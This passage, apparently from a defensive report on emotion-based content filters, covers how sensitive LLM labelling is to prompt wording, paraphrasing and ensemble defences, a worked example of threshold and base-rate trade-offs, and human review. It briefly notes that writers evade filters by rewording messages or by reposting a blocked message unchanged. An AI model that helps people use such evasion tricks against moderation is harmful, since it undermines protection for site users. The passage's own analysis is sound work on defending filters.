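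JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the shares of answers each label received under the two instructions, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and rises as they differ more.

Across the emotion and offensiveness tasks, the average difference between wordings was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Two groups of ten people can differ by chance even when they read the same instruction, which raises the human average in every comparison, so the higher average doesn't mean people were more sensitive to the wording. The standard deviation, which is more informative, was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the difference depended much more on the particular change in wording for models than for people.

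Changing the set of labels affected both people and models. Typing errors and reversed label order affected models more than people, while a request to be careful changed people's emotion labels more. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, was the most stable. Li and colleagues didn't test any commercial models.

Editing the instructions of a large language model filter may change which messages it blocks, so operators should repeat any robustness test after an edit. The model can also give different answers to the same text and instructions, so a writer might get a blocked message through by posting it again unchanged.

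### Paraphrasing the input and combining classifiers

An operator could have a language model paraphrase each message in plain words and pass the result to an ordinary classifier, instead of asking the model for the label. "I am not best pleased that you were economical with the truth" might become "I am annoyed that you lied". This could work for euphemisms, since Gavidia and colleagues found that sentiment scores became more negative when they replaced euphemisms with plain terms.

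Using a language model to paraphrase messages before classifying them could make the filter worse. Even plain rewriting made Soumik and colleagues' classifiers less accurate on angry tweets, so paraphrasing could hide anger in messages that nobody had disguised. A model instructed to bring out hidden anger may add anger that the writer never expressed. No published study appears to have tested this defence on an emotion classifier.

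The evidence on combining classifiers has a similar gap. Suppose two filters each miss 30% of evasions, and the operator flags any message that either one catches. If their errors are independent, 9% of evasions get past both (0.3 × 0.3), but if the same rewordings fool both, 30% do. The combined filter also flags every innocent message that either filter flags, so its false alarms can nearly double.

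Similar encoders probably share many weaknesses, since the rewordings that fooled BERT in Sosea and Caragea's study also lowered the scores of RoBERTa and XLNet. An encoder and a large language model might share fewer, but this needs testing on disguised messages.

### The cost of a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold is the easiest way to catch more evasions because it doesn't require a new classifier. It also causes more false alarms, and how much they matter depends on how common angry messages are, known as the base rate.

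Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments a day and human readers would judge 2% of them angry. Of those 2,000 comments, 1,500 are openly angry and 500 are worded to evade the filter. The table compares two thresholds using invented detection rates.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly angry comments caught | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 1,200 of 1,500 (80%) |
| Evasions caught | 50 of 500 (10%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
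| Innocent comments flagged | 980 of 98,000 (1%) | 4,900 of 98,000 (5%) |
| Precision | 49% | 22% |

The lower threshold catches 150 more evasions but flags 3,920 more innocent comments, about 26 for each extra evasion. It also catches 300 more openly angry comments, and if those are counted too, the ratio falls to about nine innocent comments for each extra angry one.

Precision follows from the base rate b, the recall r and the share f of innocent comments that the filter flags:

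precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

At the lower threshold, r is 1,400/2,000, or 0.70, and f is 0.05. With a base rate of 2%, precision is 0.014/(0.014 + 0.049), or 22%. If 20% of comments were angry, the same filter would have a precision of 78%. Precision measured on a test set with many angry messages will therefore be higher than the filter's precision on a site where anger is rare.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

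The operator could block comments that score above 0.5 and send those between 0.15 and 0.5 to human reviewers. In the example, reviewers would get 4,370 comments a day, of which 450 are angry. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 36 person-hours a day. The review would protect many innocent writers from automatic blocking, but 300 of the 500 evasions would score below 0.15 and never reach a reviewer. Sarcasm that the classifier confidently labels "joy" would also get through.

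Choosing which comments to review is harder still if the classifier's confidence doesn't match human uncertainty. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* compared four zero-shot language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the RoBERTa classifier that SamLowe documents, and concluded that language models don't capture people's uncertainty about emotion. Such a model may confidently label a comment that readers would disagree about, giving the operator no reason to send it for review.

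Reviewers make mistakes too. Oprea and Magdy's readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and Li and colleagues found that a small change to the instructions can alter how people label emotion. Showing reviewers the earlier conversation could help, but it takes more time and exposes more of users' private messages.

An operator who reviews only uncertain comments can't tell how many evasions score low enough to pass unnoticed. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged comments would help. In the example, the lower threshold leaves 93,700 comments unflagged, and 600 of them are angry. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would find about six angry comments, roughly half of them deliberate evasions. At 30 seconds per comment, the review would take more than eight hours and yield about three new examples for retraining.
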